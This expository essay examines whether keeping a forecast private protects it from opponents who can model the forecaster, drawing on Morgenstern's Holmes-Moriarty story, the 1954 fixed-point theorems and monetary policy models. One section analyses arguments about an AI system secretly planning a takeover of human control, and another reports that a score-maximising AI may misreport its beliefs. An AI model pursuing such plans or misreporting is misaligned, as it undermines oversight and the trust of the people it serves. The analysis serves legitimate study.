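# Whether keeping a forecast private stops it from changing what it predicts when opponents can model the forecaster

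## Public forecasts, private forecasts and opponents who think ahead

People react to forecasts about themselves. A forecast of a petrol shortage, for example, can send drivers out to fill their tanks, which brings the shortage on sooner. Economists, sociologists and philosophers have studied this problem since the 1920s, mostly for published forecasts. Keeping a forecast secret stops people from hearing it, but they may still react if they can work out for themselves what the forecaster must have concluded.

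Here, a forecaster is a person, institution or AI system that makes a prediction and may act on it. An opponent is anyone whose behaviour the forecaster predicts and who would gain if the prediction failed.

A *public forecast* is one that the people it concerns learn of before they act. The evening weather bulletin is public, and walkers who hear that rain is coming pack a coat. A *private forecast* never reaches the people it concerns. For example, a commuter might expect most drivers to take the main road tomorrow and quietly plan to take the back road. A *reflexive forecast* changes the outcome it predicts, through its existence or its content. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a traffic service that predicts an empty route, so that drivers switch to it and fill it up. A forecast can also help make itself true, as when a video platform predicts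 that a visitor will like a clip, displays it prominently and so makes a click more likely. The weather bulletin is public but not reflexive, because the rain falls whether or not anyone packs a coat.

The distinction between private and public predictions goes back to the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani (1954). As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner summarise their account, only public predictions have causal power over events. One forecaster can hold both kinds at once. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, imagines a forecaster who announces that seven eighths of a group will cooperate, while knowing that the true share will be half of whatever she announces. She privately expects seven sixteenths, so her public forecast turns out false and her private one true. A private forecast can leak through its holder's visible actions, or through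 the prices those actions shift, but Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, holds that reacting to such behaviour differs fundamentally from reacting to a public prediction.

### Holmes and Moriarty

Oskar Morgenstern, the Austrian economist who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, gave the problem its classic form in his 1928 thesis on economic forecasting. An economic forecast published with authority, he argued, would itself cause economic activity, and that activity would change the outcomes the forecast was about. Revising the forecast does not obviously help. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, describe the regress that led people to think correct public prediction impossible: the forecaster allows for the public's reaction, publishes the adjusted figure, finds that the public's reaction to the new figure has falsified it as well, and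 so on without end. (Theorems of 1954 showed that, under certain conditions, some forecast survives its own announcement.)

Morgenstern also told a story in which the same regress appears although nobody announces anything. It is in the thesis and again in a 1935 article on perfect foresight, which the economist David Glasner quotes at length in *Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium* on his blog, Uneasy Money. Sherlock Holmes leaves London on the Dover train with Moriarty in pursuit. Holmes has seen Moriarty at the London station, knows how clever he is, and expects him to take a faster special train and wait at Dover. So Holmes gets off at a station on the way. Moriarty does race to Dover, and Holmes escapes.

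Holmes tells nobody his forecast. But Morgenstern asks what a cleverer Moriarty, with a better estimate of Holmes's mind, would have done. That Moriarty would have foreseen the early exit and gone to the intermediate stop himself, so Holmes's forecast would have been wrong even though he had kept it private. If Holmes had instead forecast that Moriarty would go to the intermediate stop, he would have stayed on the train, and Moriarty could have foreseen that too.

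| Holmes's private forecast | What Holmes does | What Moriarty does if he works the forecast out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moriarty will go to Dover | Gets off at the intermediate stop | Goes to the intermediate stop | Forecast false, Holmes caught |
| Moriarty will go to the intermediate stop | Rides on to Dover | Goes to Dover | Forecast false, Holmes caught |

Holmes can notice that Moriarty has seen through him, which moves him from the first row to the second. Moriarty can notice that too, which moves them both back. Morgenstern called this an endless chain of conjectures and counter-conjectures. He thought that only an arbitrary decision could break it, not further knowledge, and that the other man would then have to foresee that decision. He added drily that so much thinking might leave both men unable to act, or that the less intelligent man might surrender at Victoria Station.

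The trouble comes from the way the two men's interests fit together. Palacio-Vera sorts people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers choosing between two roads are hermits, and depositors who are wondering whether to join a bank run are trackers. Two hermits can settle down, one on each road. Two trackers can settle down as well, either both leaving their money in the bank or both taking it out. Holmes wants to be wherever Moriarty is not, and Moriarty wants to be wherever Holmes is. One is a hermit and the other a tracker, and no pair of choices leaves both of them content. (Palacio-Vera's model is about crowds in which no single person matters, so the labels fit a duel only loosely.)

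In the version Morgenstern tells first, Holmes predicts correctly because Moriarty stops thinking one step too soon, so the story does not show that private forecasts always fail. Holmes has to reason exactly one step further than Moriarty. If he credits Moriarty with a step that Moriarty never takes, he stays on the train to Dover and meets him there. A forecaster can therefore be much cleverer than the opponent and still lose by overrating him.

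Morgenstern drew a broader conclusion, that unlimited foresight is incompatible with economic equilibrium. Glasner sides with Friedrich Hayek, who answered in 1937 that equilibrium is a state in which everyone's plans fit together, so correct foresight is part of its definition, not a special power that brings it about. On that reading, the conclusion is narrower: a single chase has no equilibrium if neither man may choose at random (game theory's later solution), and without an equilibrium the two men cannot both have correct foresight.

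### Accuracy and advantage

People can easily confuse whether a secret forecast can be accurate with whether it gives its holder an advantage, meaning that she does better by acting on it than she would have without it.

A grain merchant who correctly expects a poor harvest earns nothing from the forecast if every other merchant expects the same, because the price has already risen. The economist Ludwig von Mises wrote in *Human Action* that in business generally, only "foresight better than that of the rest" brings profit. A forecaster can also succeed with a false forecast. Suppose Holmes expects Moriarty at the intermediate stop and so rides on to Dover. If Moriarty never left London, the forecast was false, but Holmes is still safe.

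*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) studies forecasts that shape their own outcomes, and judges their validity by a stronger form of calibration. A forecaster is calibrated when, for example, 30 percent of the events she gives a 30 percent chance happen. Perdomo proves that a learning algorithm can always find forecasts that pass the stronger test, however people react to them, as long as the outcomes stay within a bounded range. He also proves that such forecasts can be perfectly calibrated and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

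A simple example helps explain the second result. Suppose an event happens with whatever probability *p* the forecaster announces. Her average squared error is then *p*(1 − *p*). If she always announces 50 percent, the event happens half the time and her error is 1/4, the largest possible under this rule. If she always announces 100 percent, the event always happens and her error is zero. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps someone decide what to do.

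An opponent who works out a private forecast can therefore make it false, take away the forecaster's advantage, or both. In the railway chase, he does both in a single move. In the grain market, the forecast stays accurate but is no longer profitable once the rival merchants work it out.

### The dispute over AI takeover

Some researchers fear that an AI system with its own aims could take control from humans through a long plan, hidden until nobody could stop it. Any such plan would require the system to predict what engineers, regulators, rival firms and governments would do at each stage, including how they would respond to its earlier moves. Critics have challenged the plan's reliance on these predictions.

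*AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, a 2022 essay by the computer scientists Barak and Edelman, makes the fullest case that AI systems would not be much better than humans at long-range strategy, even if they were far better across many fields and some pursued goals over years. The essay compares human affairs to the weather. Over a few days, an elaborate forecasting model beats a simple one by a wide margin, but the margin shrinks as the horizon grows, until neither does better than a rule of thumb. Barak and Edelman argue that human affairs are chaotic in a similar way because they involve large numbers of people who are hard to predict individually. They conclude that strategies built on branching trees of "moves and counter-moves" are far less useful in the world than in chess. They add that the AI's rivals would be humans with powerful AI tools of their own, which would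 further reduce its advantage.

As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. Doctors average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and chief executives of firms with 250 or more employees about 0.85. If raw information processing were the key to leadership, they argue, chief executives ought to come from the top tenth of a percent, around three standard deviations above the mean. This is fairly weak support, because the scores compare humans with other humans over a narrow range and are little guide to a system far outside it. The weather argument supports their case more strongly, and it does not depend on who is forecasting.

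*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) rejects the scenario in which an AI rewrites itself into a superintelligence. It argues that this would require the AI to improve rapidly at predicting its environment, and uses a Bayesian model of a reasoning agent to argue that such improvement has important limits. *The Power of Intelligence*, a page on the forum mirror GreaterWrong, contains a purer form of the chaos argument, that a provably chaotic system offers diminishing returns to intelligence, although its long-run statistics may stay predictable. *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, in The New Atlantis, argues that a villain with no body has to work through people it persuades, bribes or blackmails, so it must also manage the humans on its own side.

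Morgenstern's objection is narrower than these arguments: a plan that rests on predicting people fails because people respond to the prediction. Chaos would spoil a long forecast even if nobody cared what the AI expected. Barak and Edelman's discussion of counter-moves comes closest to his objection, but even there they emphasize complexity.

An obvious reply to the narrower objection is that an AI need not publish its forecasts. If people never learn what it expects of them, they can't react to its expectations. This reply applies the 1954 distinction between public and private forecasts, which was drawn with economists announcing predictions in mind, to an agent that hides its predictions.

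Morgenstern's story answers that reply, since Moriarty never needed to hear the forecast. An agent's *type* consists of the aims, information and abilities that settle how it chooses. Opponents who know a capable agent's type may be able to work out what it expects and what it will do about it. A capable agent may even be easier to predict in this way than a bungling one, because it makes fewer moves that do not serve its aims. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar argument. It argues that the smarter an AI is, the harder it is to predict its exact moves and the easier it is to predict that it will reach the outcome it is aiming for. Its example is the chess program Stockfish, which a human can be sure will win without being able to guess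 its next move.

That example also shows that opponents can forecast accurately without gaining any advantage. A player who knows that Stockfish will win still doesn't know which move to guard against. So the second reply succeeds only if opponents can guess the part of the plan they need to know to interfere with it.

A reader's comment under *superintelligence is not omniscience*, a post on the LessWrong forum, points out that people cope with the weather partly by preparing for whatever comes, and that a good pinball player keeps the ball where she can control it instead of trying to calculate its path. If a capable AI worked like that, its plan would rely on fewer forecasts of people, so it would matter less whether those forecasts stayed secret, though its aims would matter as much as before.

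None of these writers sets out the whole exchange. The objection comes from critics of takeover stories. The appeal to secrecy comes from 1950s economics, and the answer to that appeal comes from combining Morgenstern's railway chase with recent writing about AI.

### Four ways to anticipate a forecast

An *anticipated forecast* is a private forecast whose content opponents have worked out, fully or partly, without being told. Moriarty could work out Holmes's forecast in four ways. He could hold the same theory of pursuits as Holmes, apply it to the same facts and reach the same conclusion. He could own a copy of Holmes, like a copy of a computer program, and run it to see the result. He could have learned Holmes's habits from many past chases, without knowing the reasoning behind them. Or he could know only that Holmes wants to get away alive, and infer his likely moves from that.

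## The 1954 theorems on forecasts that people react to

In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, responded to Morgenstern's claim that publishing a forecast of human affairs invalidates it. Grunberg and Modigliani studied forecasts of market prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Simon studied election forecasts in a paper on bandwagon and underdog effects. They all concluded that, under fairly mild conditions, at least one forecast comes true even after everyone has heard and reacted to it.

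### A market in which the forecast moves the price

Both arguments depend on a *reaction function*, which gives the outcome for each forecast that people believe the forecaster has made. The function is *p* = *R*(*P*), where *P* is the published forecast and *p* is the outcome. A *fixed point* is a forecast that comes true after people react to it, so *P* = *R*(*P*).

Suppose the price of a crop is 12 minus half the price that suppliers expect. Suppliers who expect a high price plant more, and the larger harvest pushes the price down. If nobody publishes a forecast, suppliers expect 6, so the price is 12 − 3 = 9. An economist who understands this market and keeps her forecast private can correctly forecast 9.

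If she publishes the 9 and suppliers believe her, they plant for a price of 9 and the price falls to 7.5. She could allow for this and publish 7.5 instead, but that forecast would be wrong too.

| What she publishes | What suppliers expect | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 9 |
| 9 | 9 | 7.5 |
| 7.5 | 7.5 | 8.25 |
| 8.25 | 8.25 | 7.875 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 |

Only 8 survives publication. It is the solution of *P* = 12 − *P*/2.

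Her successive corrections close in on 8, and the philosopher Roger Buck took the theorem to be about sequences like this, in which the forecaster eventually catches up with the public. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in 1965 that he had misunderstood it. A correct forecast can exist even when such corrections don't lead to it. Suppose that in a steeper market the price is 20 minus 1.5 times the price suppliers expect. Publishing 9 gives 6.5, publishing 6.5 gives 10.25, and publishing 10.25 gives 4.625, so each correction misses by more than the last. But 8 is a fixed point, since 20 − 1.5 × 8 = 8, and a forecaster who knows the rule can solve for it and publish it the first time.

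### Why a fixed point must exist

The theorem requires the values to lie within fixed bounds and *R* to be continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never produces a sudden jump in the outcome.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner reproduce Simon's argument as a drawing exercise. The forecast runs along the bottom of a square and the outcome up the side, both from 0 to 1. The forecast equals the outcome along the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The curve of *R* starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it. Any line drawn from one edge to the other without lifting the pencil or leaving the square must touch the diagonal. In algebra, *R*(*P*) − *P* is zero or more at the left edge and zero or less at the right edge, so by the intermediate value theorem it equals zero for some *P* from 0 to 1.

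Both conditions are needed. If the curve can jump, it can pass from one side of the diagonal to the other without touching it. If the values have no upper limit, the outcome could always be one unit higher than the forecast, and the curve would then run parallel to the diagonal and never meet it.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the result to a forecaster who announces several numbers at once, such as the prices of wheat and barley. If someone stretches or squashes a rubber disc without tearing it, then lays it back inside its original outline, at least one point ends up where it began. This isn't true of a ring, because turning it slightly moves every point. The possible pairs of prices for two crops, each with a lowest and a highest value, form a rectangle with no hole in it, so the theorem applies.

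In an election, the forecast is again a single number. Suppose a candidate would win 52 percent of the vote if nobody published a poll, and each point above 50 in the published figure brings her another 0.2 points from people who like to back a winner. Then *R*(*P*) = 52 + 0.2 × (*P* − 50). If a pollster publishes 52, the candidate will get 52.4. The fixed point is 52.5, because the 2.5 points above 50 add half a point to her vote. If voters instead sympathise with the loser, and each point above 50 reduces her vote by 0.2 points, the correct figure to publish is about 51.7.

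A strong enough underdog effect could change the winner. If each published point above 50 lowered her share by 1.5 points, publishing 52 would leave her with 49 and she would lose. But publishing 50.8 would be correct, and she would still win. A correct forecast above 50 exists whenever a poll showing a dead heat would leave her on 52, because the curve then starts above the diagonal at 50 and has to meet it somewhere before 100.

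### What the papers show about private forecasts

Grunberg and Modigliani began with a market model whose equations have a solution, which Palacio-Vera explains is the correct private forecast. By their theorem, if a correct private forecast is possible and *R* meets the two conditions, a correct public forecast is also possible. They concluded that the major difficulties of predicting social events are "those of private predictions".

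That conclusion means that whatever makes it hard to forecast a crop price in secret, such as poor data or a mistaken theory, also makes it hard to forecast the price in public, and that publishing the forecast does not make an otherwise possible prediction impossible. It is not a warning that private forecasts are unsafe, though it is easy to misread as one.

This work assumes, without proving, that people don't react to private forecasts. The function *R* takes only the published forecast as its input, so the economist's unpublished 9 doesn't enter into it. Suppliers go on expecting 6 because the example stipulates that they do.

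The premise is reasonable for an economist whose forecast no farmer has any reason to guess. But 9 is the correct private forecast only because suppliers expect 6. If they came to expect 9 in some other way, they would plant for 9 and the price would be 7.5, just as if she had published it, because the price depends on what they expect, whatever the source.

In 1986 Grunberg separated reactions to announcements from reactions to behaviour. He was answering the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum, whose example of a reflexive prediction in the natural world was a fire-control system, which predicts where a target will be so that a gun can hit it. The system announces nothing, and its prediction affects events only through where the gun points. Grunberg therefore recognised that people can respond to a forecast nobody has told them, but only after its holder has done something they can see. His two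 categories do not cover an opponent who works out the forecast before its holder acts.

Levmore's *Capital Markets and Oracles* (2026) still relies on the same premise. Levmore argues that the way to test a prophet's skill is to have her make predictions "in a black box", with no announcements, so that no response can make them true or false. He claims only that this works against people who respond to what they hear, and he says he has in mind audiences who are rational but not "hyperrational". A hyperrational audience, he notes, would consider how far the predictor had allowed for its reaction, and would have to account for her ability to think several steps ahead.

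### What the forecaster has to know

The economist could solve for 8 because she knew the formula for the price. Palacio-Vera objects that this requires her to know a great deal, including every equation in the model and how far suppliers will believe the forecast. Suppose they give her figure and their own guess of 6 equal weight. If she publishes 8, they expect 7 and the price is 8.5. The correct figure to publish is now 8.4, which leads them to expect 7.2. Each degree of trust has its own fixed point, so she has to know how much suppliers trust her before she publishes. A correct public forecast may therefore exist without any forecaster finding it. Palacio-Vera also reports a 1964 extension by the economist K. W. Rothschild, in which the price settles down if the public forecast is exactly right and never reaches equilibrium otherwise.

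Perdomo offers a partial answer. The 1954 papers proved that a fixed point exists but gave no efficient way to find it. His method does not require knowing *R*. The forecaster publishes forecasts, observes the outcomes and adjusts. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so a hundred times as much data cuts it to about a tenth. This suits a hospital that predicts thousands of patients' risk of heart disease, but it would not help much with a single election or negotiation.

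Palacio-Vera's own model drops the assumption that forecasters know how people form their expectations, and it lets people revise those expectations when they turn out wrong. The results depend on who is in the crowd. For example, drivers choosing between two roads are all hermits in his sense, because they want the road that others avoid. If they expect 70 percent to take road A, only 30 percent do. If everyone then corrects the full error and expects 30 percent, 70 percent take it the next day, and the traffic keeps swinging forever. If drivers correct only three quarters of the error each time, their expectations go from 70 to 40 to 55 to 47.5 percent, and settle at 50. A forecaster who says 50 will be right in the end even if many drivers ignore her, because the roads themselves determine where the traffic settles.

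Trackers, by contrast, copy what they expect others to do. If everyone in a bank panic is a tracker, withdrawals will reach whatever level people expect. Any public forecast then comes true if everyone believes it, so the hard part is making people believe it. A private forecast is generally impossible, because expectations can shift abruptly and nothing else determines the outcome. When people are hermits, the hard part is working out the correct private forecast. Palacio-Vera concludes that Grunberg and Modigliani's result holds only where hermits make up a significant share of the group.

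He also doubts, for reasons unrelated to secrecy, that private forecasts are easy even in the favourable case. The equilibrium must be unique, it must withstand random shocks, and people must reach it before circumstances move it.

A forecaster may also know the fixed point and prefer not to publish it. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) examines forecasters who are scored for accuracy. The scoring rules reward honest reports when the report cannot affect the event, but the incentive changes when it can. According to *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, a forum post on the same work, an AI that maximises such a score may misreport its beliefs even when a fixed point exists.

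For example, suppose an event has a 20 percent chance of happening, plus 0.6 points for each point of probability that the forecaster announces. The fixed point is 50 percent, where her average squared error is 0.25. If she announces 100 percent, the event happens 80 percent of the time and her error falls to 0.2. She scores better by announcing a figure she knows is wrong, so anyone who wanted her real opinion would have to find out her private forecast.

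### Reactions that jump

The most persistent objection to the theorems concerns continuity. The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert argued that Simon was wrong to use continuous variables for votes. Barrow (1998) made a similar objection in *In short*, a letter to Times Higher Education, writing that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". He was answering the economist Steven Durlauf, who had written in a review that this criticism of Simon missed the point.

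Durlauf has the stronger argument when reactions are gentle. If the bandwagon election has exactly 100 voters, nobody can win 52.5 votes. Publishing 52 gives 52.4, which rounds to 52, and publishing 53 gives 52.6, which rounds to 53. Rounding to whole votes therefore gives the pollster two correct forecasts instead of one. In an electorate of millions, the effect of rounding would be too small to notice.

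Large jumps are more serious, and people's reactions can produce them without rounding. Suppose a party would win 60 percent of the vote, but a third of its supporters stay at home whenever the published forecast is 55 percent or higher, because the result looks safe. Out of every 100 voters, that leaves 40 for the party and 40 against it, so its share drops to 50 percent. No published forecast can be correct, because any forecast of 55 percent or higher leads to a result of 50 percent and any lower forecast leads to 60 percent. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that the 1954 result has survived several attacks on its logic and mathematics, but that the sociologist Richard Henshel concluded in 1995 that the result rarely applies because smooth reaction functions fit society so badly.

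*Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982), a paper in the philosophy journal Inquiry, argues that the burden of Simon's proof rests on prior assumptions about society, not on mathematics. The paper also objects to treating people's access to social knowledge as an oddity at the margins of social science. This objection has some force for private forecasts, because the 1954 model leaves out anything people might know about the forecaster. Simon replied in the same issue and returned to the question in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997).

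In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) used a general model of exchange under uncertainty to show that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

A case much simpler than Jordan's model shows how using more data can make a forecast worse. A forecaster knows whether the season will be wet or dry, but traders do not. If traders stay ignorant, the price is 8 in a wet year and 10 in a dry one. If they know the season, they adjust and the price is 9 either way. If she publishes different figures for wet and dry years, traders can tell the seasons apart, so the price is 9 in both and at least one of her figures is wrong. If she publishes 9 every year, traders learn nothing and the price is 8 or 10. Her forecast is then right on average, but only because she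 ignored what she knew about the season.

The reaction jumps here because any difference between the two published figures, however small, is enough to reveal the season. Publishing 8.99 in wet years and 9.01 in dry ones reveals it just as fully as publishing 8 and 10, while publishing 9 in both reveals nothing.

### Whether polls and odds move votes

The 0.2 in the election example is invented. The real figure is hard to measure because nobody can run the same election twice, once with polls and once without. One forecaster interviewed for *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024) gave the British election of 1970 as an example of a self-defeating forecast. On his account, Harold Wilson's Labour government was looking for a landslide, Labour voters didn't bother to vote on a lovely summer's day, and Edward Heath won. He may be right, but the polls could also have been wrong before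 voters reacted to them.

Experiments avoid this problem by randomising what people see. David Rothschild and Neil Malhotra showed people in a national sample different figures for public support for three policies, or for the probability that the policies would pass. The poll figures changed people's own attitudes, but the probabilities had no effect. Low support put people off a policy, but high support did not attract them. If votes for candidates worked the same way, a published figure of 52 percent would need no correction, because *R* would be flat above 50 percent. Opinions about policies may not be a good guide to votes, though.

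In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues trace the bandwagon effect to mental shortcuts and the underdog effect to concerns about fairness. Both effects can occur in one electorate, so a poll could change many individual votes but leave the total about the same.

The case that betting odds change behaviour is weaker for ordinary voters. In *Price as Focal Point*, Nechepurenko (2026) accepts that the effects of public forecasts on behaviour are mixed and often overstated, but argues that odds matter chiefly through donors, party officials and journalists. He compares two jumps in the price of a Trump win on the prediction market Polymarket during the 2024 American presidential race. After Joe Biden's debate with Donald Trump in June, the price rose by about 11 points, but four hours later it was only 2 points above where it started.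 After the attempt on Trump's life in July, it rose by about the same amount and stayed there. Nechepurenko predicts that the second rise had much more influence on the people who run campaigns.

It remains a prediction. His index of a signal's social force is based on trading patterns, not on any record of what donors or officials did afterward, and some of its inputs were assumed or judged by eye. By his definition, odds matter only if a change in them changes the outcome, and the price data cannot show whether it did. Donors saw the debate as well as the odds, and it is hard to say which worried them.

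A series of polls may matter more than any single poll. *Trembling toward Duverger* (2026) models an electorate in which every voter responds to the same poll and allows for a small chance that other voters will act unexpectedly. One round of revision usually leaves a stable contest between the two leading candidates. In close three-way races, though, repeated polls may keep voters switching back and forth, as the drivers did between the two roads. The paper offers this model result as a cautious suggestion about real elections.

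### An opponent who always does the opposite

All the correct public forecasts so far depended on there being an outcome that would still happen after people reacted to the forecast. An opponent who has two options and wants the forecast to fail can make sure there is no such outcome. Suppose he must go left or right. If the forecaster announces "left", he goes right, and if she announces "right", he goes left.

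The forecaster still cannot be right if she announces a probability. Let *P* be the announced chance that her opponent goes left, and *R*(*P*) the actual chance once he has heard it. He goes left whenever *P* is below 50 percent and right otherwise, so *R*(*P*) is either 100 percent or zero. On Simon's square, the line runs along the top, jumps to the bottom at the halfway mark and never touches the diagonal, where the forecast would be correct. *R* stays within its bounds, but it is not continuous, so the theorem does not apply.

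The gap closes if the opponent is willing to toss a coin when the forecast is exactly 50 percent, since he then has no prediction to contradict. That makes 50 percent a fixed point, but it doesn't help a forecaster who has to decide which way to go to meet him.

Perdomo's method also handles this opponent, since it allows random forecasts and reactions that change abruptly. Half the time, the forecaster could announce a 49 percent chance that he goes left, and the other half, 51 percent. The opponent goes left after every 49 and right after every 51. On average she announces 50 percent and he goes left 50 percent of the time, so she will pass any calibration test too coarse to tell 49 from 51, even though he always does the opposite of what she thought slightly more likely.

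Keeping a forecast private works if the opponent can't guess it. If he was going to go left anyway, "left" is then a correct forecast, and the forecaster can act on it. If he can work out what she expects, he reacts as though she had announced it, which is how the cleverer Moriarty would have caught Holmes. The market economist can still be right when every supplier guesses her figure, because she can change it from 9 to 8. Against this opponent, neither "left" nor "right" stays true once he has guessed it.

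## When the public already shares the forecaster's theory

Suppliers in the crop market who know how the price depends on their own expectations can do the economist's calculation themselves, even if she tells them nothing. John Muth based a theory of markets on this possibility.

### Muth's hypothesis

Muth (1961), in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, proposed that firms' expectations are "essentially the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory". He called such expectations rational as a description of firms, not as advice to them. He claimed that firms' guesses average out to the figure that the correct theory gives for the same information. Individual firms can still be wrong or disagree with one another, and they need not solve any equations.

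He argued that if the theory predicted prices much better than the firms did, anyone who knew the theory could profit by storing goods, running a firm or selling forecasts to the other firms. Those opportunities disappear only when the firms' average expectation matches the theory's forecast.

Muth's basic market works like the crop market, where the fixed point, 8, is the only expectation consistent with the theory. Muth's suppliers come to expect their market's fixed point without an economist publishing it.

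Muth himself applied this to Grunberg and Modigliani, who had asked whether a correct forecast could stay correct after it was published. He wrote that publishing a forecast of the kind they described would barely change how the economy behaves, unless the forecaster had inside information, because people would already expect what she was about to tell them. He did not discuss keeping a forecast secret, but his argument fairly directly implies that withholding a forecast hides nothing from people if announcing it would add nothing to what they know.

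An announcement can still change the price if it tells suppliers something they could not have worked out themselves. Suppose only the economist learns that this year's seed is poor, so the price will be 15 minus half the price suppliers expect. Suppliers know the theory but not the state of the seed, so they still expect 8 and the price is 11. Her private forecast of 11 is correct, and nobody else can work it out. If she tells suppliers about the seed, they plant more and the price is 10.

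Muth's hypothesis had some support from studies of business expectations, which had found that an industry's average forecast was more accurate than naive models and as accurate as elaborate systems of equations. The studies had also found that firms generally underestimate how much conditions will change. This looks like a systematic mistake, but Muth argued that his hypothesis was consistent with both findings. Economists mostly ignored the paper until the 1970s, when Robert Lucas, Thomas Sargent and others made rational expectations central to macroeconomics.

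### A forecast that people partly guess

Muth also considered a market in which only some firms have the latest information. The crop market can show something similar for a hidden forecast, although this example does not come from his paper.

Suppose suppliers' average expectation is a mixture. They give weight *w* to the economist's hidden forecast, which they have partly worked out, and the rest of the weight to their old guess of 6. A weight of 0.5 could mean that every supplier is half convinced, or that half the suppliers have worked the forecast out and the other half have not. Her forecast *F* is correct if

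*F* = 12 − [*wF* + 6(1 − *w*)]/2,

which gives *F* = (18 + 6*w*)/(2 + *w*).

| Weight on the hidden forecast | Correct private forecast | What suppliers expect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 8.67 | 6.67 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 8.4 | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The economist can be right in every row, unlike a forecaster whose opponent always does the opposite of what she predicts, but the correct figure changes as suppliers guess more of her forecast. She also loses her advantage as they do. A merchant who could buy the crop in advance at the price suppliers expect would make 3 on each unit if nobody had guessed the forecast, and nothing if everybody had.

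To find the right figure, she has to know how fully suppliers have guessed her forecast. If she assumes they have guessed it halfway when they have guessed it completely, she forecasts 8.4 and the price turns out to be 7.8. She can't easily ask them about a forecast she is hiding, whereas an economist who publishes a forecast can ask people whether they believe it.

### A forecaster whose aims are known

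The crop economist only wants to be right, but governments and central banks forecast people's behaviour to achieve goals. People who know those goals can often work out what the government or central bank will do.

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody built houses. If people do build there, its best course will be to protect them with dams and levees. Suppose the government plans to build no dams and expects this to keep people away. People know it will want to protect the houses once they are standing, so they build, and the army's engineers then build the dams. The government's forecast fails even if it never told anyone what it expected. Unless a law forbids building on the plain, the government cannot make people expect that it will build no dams.

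Kydland and Prescott conclude that economic planning is a game against rational people, not against nature. Their argument holds even if people can't predict policy perfectly, as long as they know something about how policy decisions respond to circumstances, for example that governments tend to cut taxes in recessions and raise them in booms.

They applied the same reasoning to inflation. Firms and workers agree wages in advance, so when prices rise faster than they expected, labour becomes cheaper and unemployment falls for a while. Unexpected inflation also reduces the real value of government debt. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, estimated that one percentage point of unexpected inflation would have cut the real value of the American public debt in 1981 by about $10 billion. Expected inflation brings neither benefit, because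 workers and lenders have already allowed for it.

In their model, the central bank's loss rises with the square of inflation and falls with surprise inflation. With invented numbers, it could be

loss = 0.25π² − 2(π − πᵉ),

where π is inflation in percent and πᵉ is what the public expects. By the time the bank acts, the public has formed its expectation and the bank can no longer change it. An extra point of inflation then brings a benefit of 2 and a cost of 0.5π, so the bank gains by raising inflation until it reaches 4 percent.

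| The public expects | Bank's loss if it chooses 0% | Bank's loss if it chooses 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | −4 |
| 2% | 4 | 0 |
| 4% | 8 | 4 |

Whatever inflation the public expects, the bank's loss is 4 lower if it chooses 4 percent than if it chooses zero. The public knows the formula and can work this out, so it expects 4 percent. The bank then chooses 4 percent, surprises nobody and has a loss of 4. If the public had expected zero, the same choice would have given a loss of −4, which is a net gain. The bank would still have a loss of 4 if it kept its deliberations secret.

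The bank makes no mistake here. It correctly forecasts that the public will expect 4 percent but gains nothing from the forecast. It would do better without the power to surprise anyone, since a binding rule of zero inflation would reduce its loss to 0.

Barro and Gordon treat the bank's objective as reflecting the preferences of a typical member of the public, so both sides would like lower unemployment and the public isn't trying to defeat the bank. But each person is too small to affect the total and wants only an accurate forecast. Opponents can therefore remove a forecaster's advantage just by protecting themselves, without being hostile or coordinating.

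A bank that deals with the same public every year has a reason to keep inflation low. In Barro and Gordon's example, if the bank breaks its promise, people expect the high rate the next year and then trust it again. With the numbers above, a bank that breaks a promise of zero inflation gains 4 this year and loses 4 next year. Next year's loss matters less to the bank than this year's gain, so that promise is not credible, but a promise of somewhat higher inflation can be. The lowest rate the bank can credibly promise is about 0.2 percent if it counts next year's losses at nine tenths of this year's, and about 1.3 percent if it counts them at half. People who know how much the bank cares about the future can work out this rate too, so the bank still doesn't surprise them.

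### Doubt about the forecaster's type

These results assume that people know what kind of bank they face. Barro's (1986) *Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy with Incomplete Information* drops this assumption. Some banks in the model can commit to zero inflation and always keep to it. Others can't commit, and in each period they do whatever minimises their losses from then on. The public can't directly observe which kind it has.

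Suppose people think a bank is equally likely to be committed or uncommitted, and an uncommitted bank would choose 4 percent. They then expect inflation of 2 percent, halfway between 0 and 4. If the bank is uncommitted, inflation is two points higher than people expected, and the bank's loss is 0 instead of the 4 it would have been if they had known its type. The uncommitted bank gains more when people are more confident that it is committed. If they think the probability is three in four, they expect 1 percent, and the uncommitted bank's loss is −2.

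This doubt also hurts the committed bank. People expected 2 percent inflation to guard against a dishonest bank, but the committed bank delivers zero. Wages are then too high for the prices firms can charge, and unemployment rises. The bank's loss is 4, but it would have been 0 if people had known its type.

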